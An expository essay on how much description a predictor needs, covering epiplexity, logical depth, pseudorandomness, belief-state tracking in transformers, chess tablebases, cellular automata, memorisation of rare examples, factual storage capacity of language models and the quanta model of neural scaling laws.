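To predict where Mars will be next year, an astronomer needs the planet's present position and velocity as well as Newton's law of gravitation. These *initial conditions* are part of the description. A physical simulation of the history of English would need initial conditions detailed enough to make people say *went* and not *goed*. If the laws leave the outcomes of some events to chance, the description has to list those outcomes too.

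The universe may have begun in a state that takes few bits to specify. A short program could then print its enormous history, but anyone who wanted to use that history would still have to find their own place in it, which can take as many bits as the program saves. For example, a few lines of code can print every possible text of 1,000 letters, and the answer to almost any question is among them. But there are 26^1000 such texts, so picking one out takes about 4,700 bits, the same as writing it out in full. Physical laws rule out most conceivable histories, so an observer's place in the world should take fewer bits to specify than a list of everything they will ever see, though nobody knows how many fewer.

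The other gap is running time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) grant that a program simulating basic physics might model natural data and be much simpler than today's models. But they say it would probably need more computation than any physically possible observer could carry out. A person who sees a dog has to recognise it within a second or so, from the light that reaches their eyes. A task requires a *predictor*, a program that outputs the answer or the next observation from the observations so far, within a stated limit on time and memory.

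### Description length with a time limit

Finzi and colleagues build the limit into the two-part code. They consider only programs P that assign a probability to every string of n bits and do so within T(n) steps. (The programs must also be able to draw random samples within that time.) For a random source X, the *time-bounded description length* is

MDL_T(X) = min over P of [ |P| + E log 1/P(X) ].

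Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. If P* is the program with the smallest total, its length is the *epiplexity* of the source, and the other term is the *time-bounded entropy*:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E log 1/P*(X).

Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity to measure the structure that an observer with limited time can learn, and time-bounded entropy to measure what looks random to that observer. A million tosses of a fair coin have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give all outcomes the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Giving the observer more time can never increase the sum of the two, but it can change how much each contributes.

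An older measure, *logical depth*, asks how long a short description takes to run. Charles Bennett introduced it in 1988, and a common version is

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : p prints x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s },

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x and s is a small allowance. It is the running time of the fastest program among those that are nearly as short as possible. Random strings and simple repeating ones are both shallow, because their shortest programs run quickly. A string is deep if it has a short program but every such program takes a long time, which is what one would expect of a complicated world that follows simple laws.

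We cannot prove that a particular large object has no short description if the program that produces it may run for any length of time. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that any fixed set of axioms has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any specific string. Finzi and colleagues note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. With a time limit, we could in principle find a proof by running every shorter program until its time ran out, but there are far too many programs for anyone to run.

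### Pseudorandom numbers

A *pseudorandom generator* is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that looks random. The machine-learning library JAX, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A generator is secure if no program that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish its output from coin tosses noticeably better than guessing. Equivalently, no such program can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

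Secure generators exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are fast to compute but infeasible to reverse for typical outputs. Modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.

Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Every output then has a description of 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and the program that prints it is fast. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for a generator with n bits of output, an observer limited to polynomial time faces a time-bounded entropy of

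n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c,

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that the best test has over guessing. The epiplexity is at most c + nε. To such an observer the output is a million coin tosses with nothing to learn.

The theorem concerns predictors that do not have the seed. For any one seed, a short, fast program with that seed written into it predicts the output perfectly. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can predict the output for typical seeds, even with a long table of advice. A large collection of heuristics would therefore do no better than a compact algorithm. Pseudorandom generators show that a simple process can produce output that looks like noise, but they are not evidence that any task needs a long list of rules.

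### Two states that require infinite memory

In the next example, generating a sequence and predicting it differ in the memory they need rather than the time. A source has two hidden states, A and B, and an observer sees only the digits it emits. In state A it emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with probability 1/2 each. In state B it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with probability 1/2 each.

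After a 0, the source is certainly in A. Suppose n ones follow. If the source is still in A, it stayed there n times in a row, which has a probability of 1/2^n. If it is in B, it moved there on one of the n steps, and each of these n histories also has a probability of 1/2^n. The chance that it is in B is therefore n/(n + 1). Since B emits a 0 half the time, the chance that the next digit is a 0 is

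n / (2(n + 1)).

| Ones since the last 0 | Chance that the source is in B | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Share of runs that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.333 | 75% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.375 | 50% |
| 10 | 10/11 | 0.455 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 20/21 | 0.476 | 0.002% |

The generator has only two states, but the chance is different for every n, so an exact predictor has to distinguish infinitely many situations. It has to count the ones, and the count can grow without limit.

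The predictor's program is still short, however, because it only counts the ones since the last 0 and applies the formula. The example proves that exact prediction can require unlimited memory when generation requires one bit, but it doesn't prove that a short generator can require a long predictor. The memory requirement is also modest in practice. Only about one run in 50,000 reaches 20 ones, and a predictor that stopped counting there would misjudge the chance of a 0 by at most 0.024. On average, the count carries about 2.7 bits of information.

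Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this kind of tracking inside trained networks. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an observer should assign to the hidden states, given the digits so far. Write it as a row of numbers η, and let T(x) be the table of probabilities that the source emits x while moving from one given state to another. After the observer sees x, the new belief state is

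η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Applying this rule n times with x = 1, starting from certainty about A, gives the n/(n + 1) above.

The main source Shai and colleagues studied had three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They trained a transformer to predict the source's next symbol, then searched for a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal, which became sharper during training. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fit collapsed to a single point at the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

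A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The transformer still represented these states differently, because they give different probabilities for later bits. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but only loosely matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

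These sources had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test how the networks compute the updates. They expect that belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so the network could only store them in compressed form. They also point out that a hidden-state source with infinitely many states can generate any text. Strings of matched brackets, for instance, require infinitely many states, but a program can generate them with just a counter. Counting states can therefore make a task look much more complicated than it is.

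### Working back to hidden causes

Finzi and colleagues give an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name of the culprit at the end of a murder mystery, a reader needs a method for working it out from the clues. The author needs no such method, because they can pick the culprit first and then invent clues to fit.

To test this idea, they generated sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol determines the probabilities of the next. They showed a transformer some of these probabilities at the start, and it had to estimate the others from the sequence. The generating program contained no estimation procedure, but the transformer learned one, and its final error matched the theoretical minimum for a predictor that uses both the given probabilities and the sequence. They estimated epiplexity from the networks' training curves, and the estimate was higher when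 they hid some of the probabilities than when they hid all or none.

The order of the data can have a similar effect. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but a predictor given the product first must factor it to predict the primes. In another experiment, transformers read chess games with either the moves or the final position first. A simple procedure turns the moves into the position, but no comparable procedure recovers the moves from the position. At larger computing budgets, putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised the estimated epiplexity.

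In these experiments the predictor seems to need a longer program than the generator, which bears directly on the tempting argument. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the predictor's program can be, even if the predictor gets more time than the generator, but they have not proved this. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they do prove that for some sources the epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. That logarithm is only about 30 for a billion bits of data, and the proof does not identify any such source.

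### Seven-piece chess endings

The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the result of every position under perfect play. Chess programs can quickly look up that result for positions with few pieces in *endgame tablebases*, which are files of stored answers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, one such set for seven pieces takes over 16.7 tebibytes (about 18.4 terabytes).

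A short program can produce these tables. According to Lichess, a free chess website, the program works backwards from checkmates and known wins, a method called *retrograde analysis*. It first lists every position with the given pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the tables for those positions first.

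There are about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces, so the tables use about a third of a bit per position. They are already heavily compressed, since a plain entry of win, draw or loss would take 1.6 bits. The six-piece tables take about 160 gigabytes, so adding a seventh piece made the tables more than a hundred times larger while the rules stayed the same length.

With no time limit, the rules and a short program describe perfect play. If each answer must arrive within a second, the shortest description in general use is about 147 trillion bits long. Searching forward from the position does not avoid the problem, because some wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves.

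This comparison concerns known methods and proves no lower bound. Beginners learn a few lines of advice for winning with a king and queen against a lone king, and those lines replace a table of roughly 40,000 positions. A similar set of rules for seven pieces may exist without anyone having found it. It would have to be extremely accurate, though. A small program that gave the wrong result for one position in 1,000 would leave 424 billion exceptions, and a list of corrections would take about 660 gigabytes. (Chess-playing networks are far smaller than the tables, but they make mistakes too.)

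### Systems with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has argued that many natural systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find the system's state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. His main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can take eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 possible rules.

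Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead under three of these rules. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks soon predicted it perfectly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, which produces random-looking patterns, the networks made no progress, so the estimated entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity close to zero. Rule 54 mixes regular and irregular patterns. The networks kept improving on it with more computation, and the epiplexity was high. Generators of the same length can thus produce trivial data, apparent noise or much learnable structure.

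An ordinary program can compute the exact answer for rule 30 in 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. The high entropy therefore reflects what these networks could learn to do in a single pass, and doesn't show that the task is hard for every fast program.

Another experiment with rule 54 bears more directly on whether a long collection of rules can be the best description. Patterns called gliders travel along the row and collide. An observer without time to simulate every step can still predict a good deal by learning the types of glider, their speeds and the results of their collisions. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that directly predicted the row after 64 steps with networks that also wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased.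 Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

They think the direct networks learned more and more rules about gliders, while the step-by-step networks found the short rule and applied it repeatedly. They did not examine the networks' internals to confirm this. If they are right, the time available determines whether the best description of this target is a collection of pattern rules or a compact algorithm. Writing out only every eighth row, or fewer, gave no advantage, so a few intermediate steps were not enough. For natural data at realistic budgets, Finzi and colleagues expect the opposite trend, in which more computation reveals more structure to learn.

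### Short laws at a larger scale

Predictions seldom have to be exact in every detail, which makes irreducibility less of an obstacle. Engineers predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following the molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether cellular automata can also be predicted without tracking every detail, an approach they call *coarse-graining*.

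They grouped the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell by a function C that discards some of the information. The method succeeds if there is another rule B that keeps the blocks in step with the original rule A:

C(A applied T × t times to a row) = B applied t times to C(the row).

Grouping the cells first and then running the new rule must give the same result as simulating every cell and then grouping. One step of the new rule covers T steps of the old one. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a grouping for 240 of the 256 rules.

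Rule 146 is a good example because its behaviour looks random. Its cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block given the value 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Large patches of 1s therefore shrink steadily from their edges, and it is easy to work out when a patch will vanish. The grouping discards the smaller patterns, which contain all the irregular detail.

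The evidence is weaker for systems known to be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one such rule among the 256, rule 110, which can carry out any computation. They found a grouping that gives it a predictable large-scale rule, but the grouping only marks where a certain five-cell pattern appears, and rule 110 never produces that pattern. The coarse-grained row is therefore all zeros after one step, so the prediction is correct but trivial. They could not coarse-grain rule 30 at all, and they do not know whether larger blocks would have worked. To show that a useful case is possible, they combined rules 110 and 128 in one artificial system and then ignored the half that follows rule 110.

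Rule 54 also reduces to all zeros under their method, yet Finzi and colleagues' networks learned a lot from it. Its gliders move instead of staying in a fixed block of cells, so a method based on fixed blocks misses them. A useful large-scale description may therefore depend on finding the right objects to describe, and it may need a separate rule for each kind of object and collision. Such a description is shorter than a record of every cell, but it may be longer than the eight-bit rule that generates the pattern.

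## Rare cases and facts that must be stored

The rules of chess or of a cellular automaton determine every case, even where a fast predictor needs a description much longer than the rules. No such rules determine a stranger's date of birth, so a learner has to be told it. Many rare kinds of case in ordinary classification tasks may also be impossible to derive from rules. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated how much accuracy a learner loses by not storing them.

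### The cost of ignoring examples seen once

Feldman divides the inputs into *subpopulations*, groups of similar inputs that share a label, such as close-up photographs of one species of bird. The learner receives n labelled examples and does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is. Averaged over the possible problems, its error satisfies

error ≥ opt + τ₁ × M.

Here opt is the lowest error that any learner could achieve with the same number of examples. M is the average number of examples from subpopulations seen only once that the trained learner still gets wrong. The factor τ₁ is the share of all inputs that such a subpopulation can be expected to cover:

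τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

In this formula, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the frequencies that might occur. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so the formula averages α, weighted by those probabilities. The full theorem has similar terms for examples seen twice, three times and so on. For photographs, which never repeat exactly, Feldman must also assume that learning the label of one example affects predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.

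Suppose half of all inputs belong to a few common kinds covered by a short rule. The other half fall into 5,000 subpopulations, each with a probability of 1/10,000, and the learner gets 10,000 examples. The chance that a given subpopulation never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 0.37, and the chance that it appears exactly once is almost the same. The learner therefore gets one example from each of about 1,840 subpopulations and none from another 1,840 or so.

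Since τ₁ is 1/10,000 here, a learner that gets all the once-seen examples wrong loses 18 percentage points of accuracy. If it guesses among 16 equally likely labels, it loses about 17. The subpopulations it never saw make up another 18 percent of inputs, but storing training examples cannot help with those, so opt already includes the errors on them.

In Feldman's example, 50,000 data points are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17 percent of the data points come from a subpopulation that appears only once in the sample. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error of about 15 percent, and a learner that ignores these data points has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

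The learner also has to store examples that turn out to be useless. Suppose the common half of the inputs in the first example came instead from 50 million subpopulations, each with a probability of one in 100 million. About 5,000 of these would appear once, and their labels would be almost useless later. But the learner cannot tell them from the 1,840 useful ones, so it has to store all 6,840. If every rare subpopulation were this rare, storing labels would hardly reduce error. The extra error from not storing labels comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n.

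### Storage is necessary only without a rule

The theorem penalises a learner for wrong labels but allows any method of getting them right, so the learner has to store a label only if it cannot infer it from other examples. Rare English verbs are mostly regular, so the *-ed* rule covers them. In modular addition, each pair of numbers is a rare case, yet the small networks described earlier correctly answered pairs they had never seen. The theorem therefore shows what follows if a task has a long tail of independent labels, but does not prove that any natural task has one.

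Feldman notes that the labels could also come from a pseudorandom function, which would give them a short description, but a fast learner would still have to store them.

Feldman measures the memorisation of an example by comparing training with and without it:

mem = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it).

This quantity depends on the sample as well as the target, as the table shows for the 5,000 subpopulations above.

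| Examples in the sample | Subpopulations never seen | Seen exactly once | Share of inputs in those seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,524 | 452 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 18.4% |
| 30,000 | 249 | 747 | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02% |

With 100,000 examples, the learner sees each subpopulation about ten times. Removing one example makes almost no difference, so the learner memorises hardly anything by Feldman's measure. It must still store all 5,000 labels, which take 20,000 bits if there are 16 classes and no rule connects them. A solution can therefore have a low memorisation score and still be mostly a lookup table.

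### Tests on photographs and sentences

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation in image classifiers. They trained 2,000 networks on random selections of 70 percent of ImageNet, and 4,000 on similar selections of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each photograph, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. This avoided retraining a network without each example in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

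About 32 percent of the ImageNet photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training data lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is small, but the random removal also took out about a third of those high-scoring photographs.

The theorem also predicts that a stored example should help with a few similar inputs and little else. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training photograph clearly improved accuracy on one particular test photograph. When they removed the training photographs in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent, and accuracy on the 888 test photographs in the pairs fell from 72 to 45 percent. Accuracy on the other test photographs barely fell, which is better evidence for the prediction because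 the 888 were chosen for their dependence on the removed photographs.

The strongest effects, however, came mostly from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which result from how people assembled the collections. More than 80 percent of the effects were weaker, and those pairs usually looked alike but did not come from the same set. Feldman and Zhang found such pairs for 2.9 percent of the test photographs in ImageNet. These results are evidence of a tail of rare cases that benefits from storage, but they do not measure how much of object recognition consists of such cases.

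The networks stored most of these cases in their features, not in a separate list at the output. Feldman and Zhang found 18,099 photographs in CIFAR-100 with memorisation scores above 0.25 when they retrained all the layers. Only 38 scored that high when they retrained just the last layer, using features from a network that had seen the whole dataset.

Zheng and Jiang (2022) ran similar tests on three language tasks in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, but estimated memorisation mathematically instead of training thousands of networks. On sentences from film reviews, removing the 30 percent most memorised examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing the same share at random lowered it by 0.70. In the most memorised negative reviews, about 36 percent of phrases were positive on average, compared with 23 percent across all negative reviews. One of these reviews praises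 a film's premise before condemning its clichés.

A reader who understands how the sentence changes direction can work out the verdict of such a review without having seen it before, so the review need not be an exception in the target. Zheng and Jiang's other examples are closer to separate facts. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a highly memorised example required the network to treat a keyboard as a piano, a pair of words that appeared only twice in the training data.

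Mislabelled examples also get high scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing work for grouping these with rare but valid cases. A wrong label adds to what the network stores but isn't part of the target, so counting memorised examples can overstate the number of exceptions.

### Combining stored items

A learner that stores rare items may not need to store every combination of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved this in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* for a model in which each input contains a few features and each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer. Suppose a rare feature appears once, next to common features that together contribute 8, and the answer is 11. The rare feature must then contribute 3. A learner that has worked out two rare features this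 way can add their contributions correctly even if the features never appeared together. Noise in the answers limits accuracy, and the error grows with the number of rare features in the input.

They also trained networks to add the values of three handwritten digits. They inserted ten characters from a different collection into the training data, each shown once and assigned a value from 0 to 9. Each test input contained two of these characters. Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. A network that mixed the images from its first layer had a loss of about 23. When the researchers discouraged memorisation by penalising large weights, the losses of the first three networks rose to between 0.6 and 2.9.

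The successful networks had part of the solution built in, since their design already separated the three images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only linear models and that their networks were small. The result still matters for description length, because many rare inputs may require far fewer stored entries. With a rule for combining items, 1,000 stored items are enough for a million ordered pairs.

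### Facts in language models

A learner has to store many facts about the world because it cannot work them out. For example, a network cannot work out the birthday of someone it has never read about, though it can add two numbers it has never seen together. If a model's accuracy on a kind of question depends strongly on how often the answer appeared in its training data, that suggests the model has stored the answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because frequently mentioned people also appear in more texts from which a model could infer the answer.

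*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in one formula for factual recall. It cites earlier findings that larger models memorise more of their training data and that repetition increases memorisation. It also cites a finding that common knowledge can suppress the recall of related but rarer facts. A wrong answer may therefore mean that a model failed to retrieve a fact stored in its weights.

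To measure how much a network can store, researchers use invented facts, because they know exactly how many bits these contain. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a test with biographies of imaginary people whose attributes are chosen at random. Each person's attributes, not counting the name, take about 47.6 bits. No rule can compress these attributes, so a network can do better than guessing only by storing them. Dividing the number of bits a network has learned by its number of parameters gives its capacity in bits per parameter.

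*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are unknown, cites two estimates of storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, from invented facts, is about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues' estimate, from a method that separates memorisation from generalisation, is about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. Capacity in practice also depends on repetition. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appears 100 times. Storing the facts about a million imaginary people would then require about 24 million parameters at 1,000 repetitions and 48 million at 100.

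*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* measures how wide a transformer must be to memorise N items perfectly, and finds that the width grows with the logarithm of N over the range tested. This trend must eventually end if nothing else in the network grows, because storing N independent facts takes a number of bits proportional to N.

These figures limit how much factual knowledge a model can store. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) of independent facts, and at 3.6 bits per parameter, about 29 billion bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The shortest description of those facts may need fewer bits, since a network might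 separately store facts it could have inferred from others.

### How far facts imply one another

Unlike the facts in the invented biographies, many real facts follow from others. For example, the 499,500 distances between pairs of 1,000 cities can all be computed from the cities' latitudes and longitudes, which are only 2,000 numbers. Similarly, anyone who knows that a person was born in Lyon and that Lyon is in France does not need to store the country of birth.

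The saving can be large. Choosing one of 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits, so listing the country of birth of a million people takes up to 7.6 million bits. If we already have each person's town of birth, a table that assigns 50,000 towns to countries can replace that list and takes only about 380,000 bits.

Other facts about a person can make an answer more likely without settling it. A surname may suggest a country, and a profession may suggest a century, but hardly anything predicts the day a person was born. A date within a known century takes about 15 bits to store, or 15 million bits for a million people, and no known rule reduces that by more than a little.

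It is harder to judge how much of common sense consists of independent facts. Lillicrap and Kording presented their facts about balloons as independent, but you can partly infer that a balloon bursts when pricked from the fact that it is made of stretched rubber. You can't infer from the rubber that there is a famous song about red balloons. The invented biographies can't be used to estimate what share of common knowledge is like the song, because their attributes are independent by design.

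The largest attempt to write common sense down by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. It was meant to contain what people take for granted everywhere, such as that the dead stay dead, whereas rule-based expert systems each covered a narrow field. Its staff entered these statements in formal logic, and a program drew conclusions from them. By the late 2010s, after more than a thousand person-years of work, Cyc contained roughly 25 million statements. It had some commercial and government uses, but it did not reach Lenat's goal of containing enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

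Cyc could draw conclusions, so its staff had good reason to leave out anything that followed from existing entries. They still needed millions of entries, which suggests that common sense does not follow from a few principles, or at least not from principles that people can easily put into logic. But the total is a poor estimate of how much common sense there is, because the collection was never complete and a better choice of concepts might have made many entries unnecessary.

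At an assumed 50 bits per statement, 25 million statements take 1.25 billion bits. About 600 million parameters could hold that at 2 bits per parameter, so storage space was not the obstacle.

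## Power-law scaling explained by many discrete skills

If a task consists largely of separate facts and skills, bigger networks should do better at it because they have room for more of them. Language models do improve with size, and very regularly. A language model's *loss* is the average number of bits it takes to encode the next token with the model's probabilities. In a two-part code for a text, it is the second part divided by the number of tokens. *Neural scaling laws* are formulas for how the loss falls as the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the number of training steps grows. Over a wide range it follows a power law such as

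L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−α_N).

Here N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the lowest loss any model can reach. The difference between the two losses is the *excess loss*, and α_N is the *scaling exponent*. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for language models in 2020, which means that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent.

Such a smooth curve is odd if networks learn skills suddenly, as small networks did with modular addition. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the curve is smooth because it averages over very many sudden steps.

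### From frequencies to exponents

The steps in their model are *quanta*, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a network has either learned or not. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might carry out an algorithm. The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Many natural prediction tasks break down into a countable set of quanta.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Its loss then depends only on how many it has learned.
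3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

Suppose that a randomly chosen token requires the quantum ranked k with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that each token requires only one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that token from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

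L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The second bracket is the probability that a token requires a quantum the network lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (αζ(α+1)) × n^(−α),

so the excess loss is proportional to n^(−α). The quanta do not all have to save the same number of bits. If each one predicts a particular word, for instance, rarer quanta save more, and Michaud and colleagues still get a power law with a small logarithmic correction.

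If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number learned, n, is proportional to N, and the parameter exponent is α. For data, the paper assumes that a network needs to see τ examples of a quantum to learn it. In D examples, quantum k appears about D × p_k times, so the last quantum learned satisfies D × p_n = τ. Hence n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent is smaller because each further quantum is rarer than the one before. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

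For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083. At that exponent, halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. By the formulas above, this requires about 4,200 times as many parameters and about 8,500 times as much data.

These numbers are very sensitive to the exponent. The exponent 0.083 describes how the average loss falls when the floor is treated as zero. Fits that first subtract an estimated floor give larger exponents, such as 0.35 in DeepMind's 2022 scaling study for its Chinchilla language model. At 0.35, halving the excess loss takes only about seven times as many quanta. The table shows how much of the excess loss remains in each case.

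| Quanta learned | Excess loss left at α = 0.083 | Excess loss left at α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 7% |
| 1 million | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1 billion | 17% | 0.06% |

Marcus Hutter had published a similar model in 2021. In his version, a learner masters a feature after seeing it once, and features with power-law frequencies again produce a learning curve that follows a power law in the amount of data. Individual learning curves fluctuate more than when the threshold τ is large, because they depend more on which rare features the learner happens to have seen.

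### Five hundred parity tasks

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a task that meets their assumptions. Each input has 500 control bits, only one of which is a 1, followed by 100 task bits. The position of the 1 selects one of 500 subtasks, each a sparse parity problem on three of the task bits. The researchers chose those three bits at random for each subtask and set α to 0.4, so the kth most common subtask appeared in proportion to k^(−1.4).

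The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped. These drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. Wider networks and networks trained on more data also learned more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent.

The exponents matched the theory only approximately. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes. The number of subtasks learned grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted.

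The experiment shows that many abrupt steps can add up to a power law. It is not evidence that natural text has this structure, because parity tasks almost guarantee abrupt learning.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) tested the order of learning in a less artificial setting, using AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself. The frequencies of board positions followed Zipf's law, and the networks reduced their errors on common positions first, even though those positions were harder to model. In some games, larger networks played no better. The frequency curve in those games had an unusual shape, with endgame positions among the most common. These results support the claim about order but do not show whether learning comes in indivisible steps.

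### Do abilities appear abruptly?

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, which translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers. Most tokens had a loss close to zero, and tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average. The losses did not fall into solved and unsolved groups, as they do in the parity task.

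For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens *monogenic*, after traits that depend on a single gene. More often the loss fell at several sizes, and they call such tokens *polygenic*, assuming that many quanta each help a little. Under this assumption, most of the evidence against the hypothesis no longer counts against it, because enough small steps can fit any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that treating learning as a smooth process might be simpler.

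In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these *emergent abilities*. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps can result from how researchers score the answers. For example, a test might count a five-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. If accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 59 percent.

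This objection is weaker against sharp drops in the loss on single tokens, because the loss reflects partial progress. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which measuring the loss separately for groups of examples revealed breakthroughs hidden by the average. But Michaud and colleagues had only one training run for each model size, and warned that some of their sharp drops could be noise. In *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, a January 2026 essay, Michaud acknowledges that the loss curves for many tokens are smooth and that some sharp drops vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its data. Drops that vary with the seed reflect the particular training run rather than the task.

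Arithmetic is a difficult case for the hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues give 2534 + 7261 as an example of text that a model can continue only if it can calculate. But Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B developed its arithmetic heuristics gradually during training. If each heuristic counts as a quantum, then addition as a whole does not, and it is unclear how finely a skill must be divided before its parts are indivisible.

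Michaud writes that he knows of no clean experiment that would falsify the hypothesis, and he now leans towards a weaker version. The derivation would still hold under some weaker versions, because it requires only many pieces of knowledge whose usefulness follows a power law and a network that learns them roughly in order of usefulness. If the network learned each piece gradually, the total would still follow a power law.

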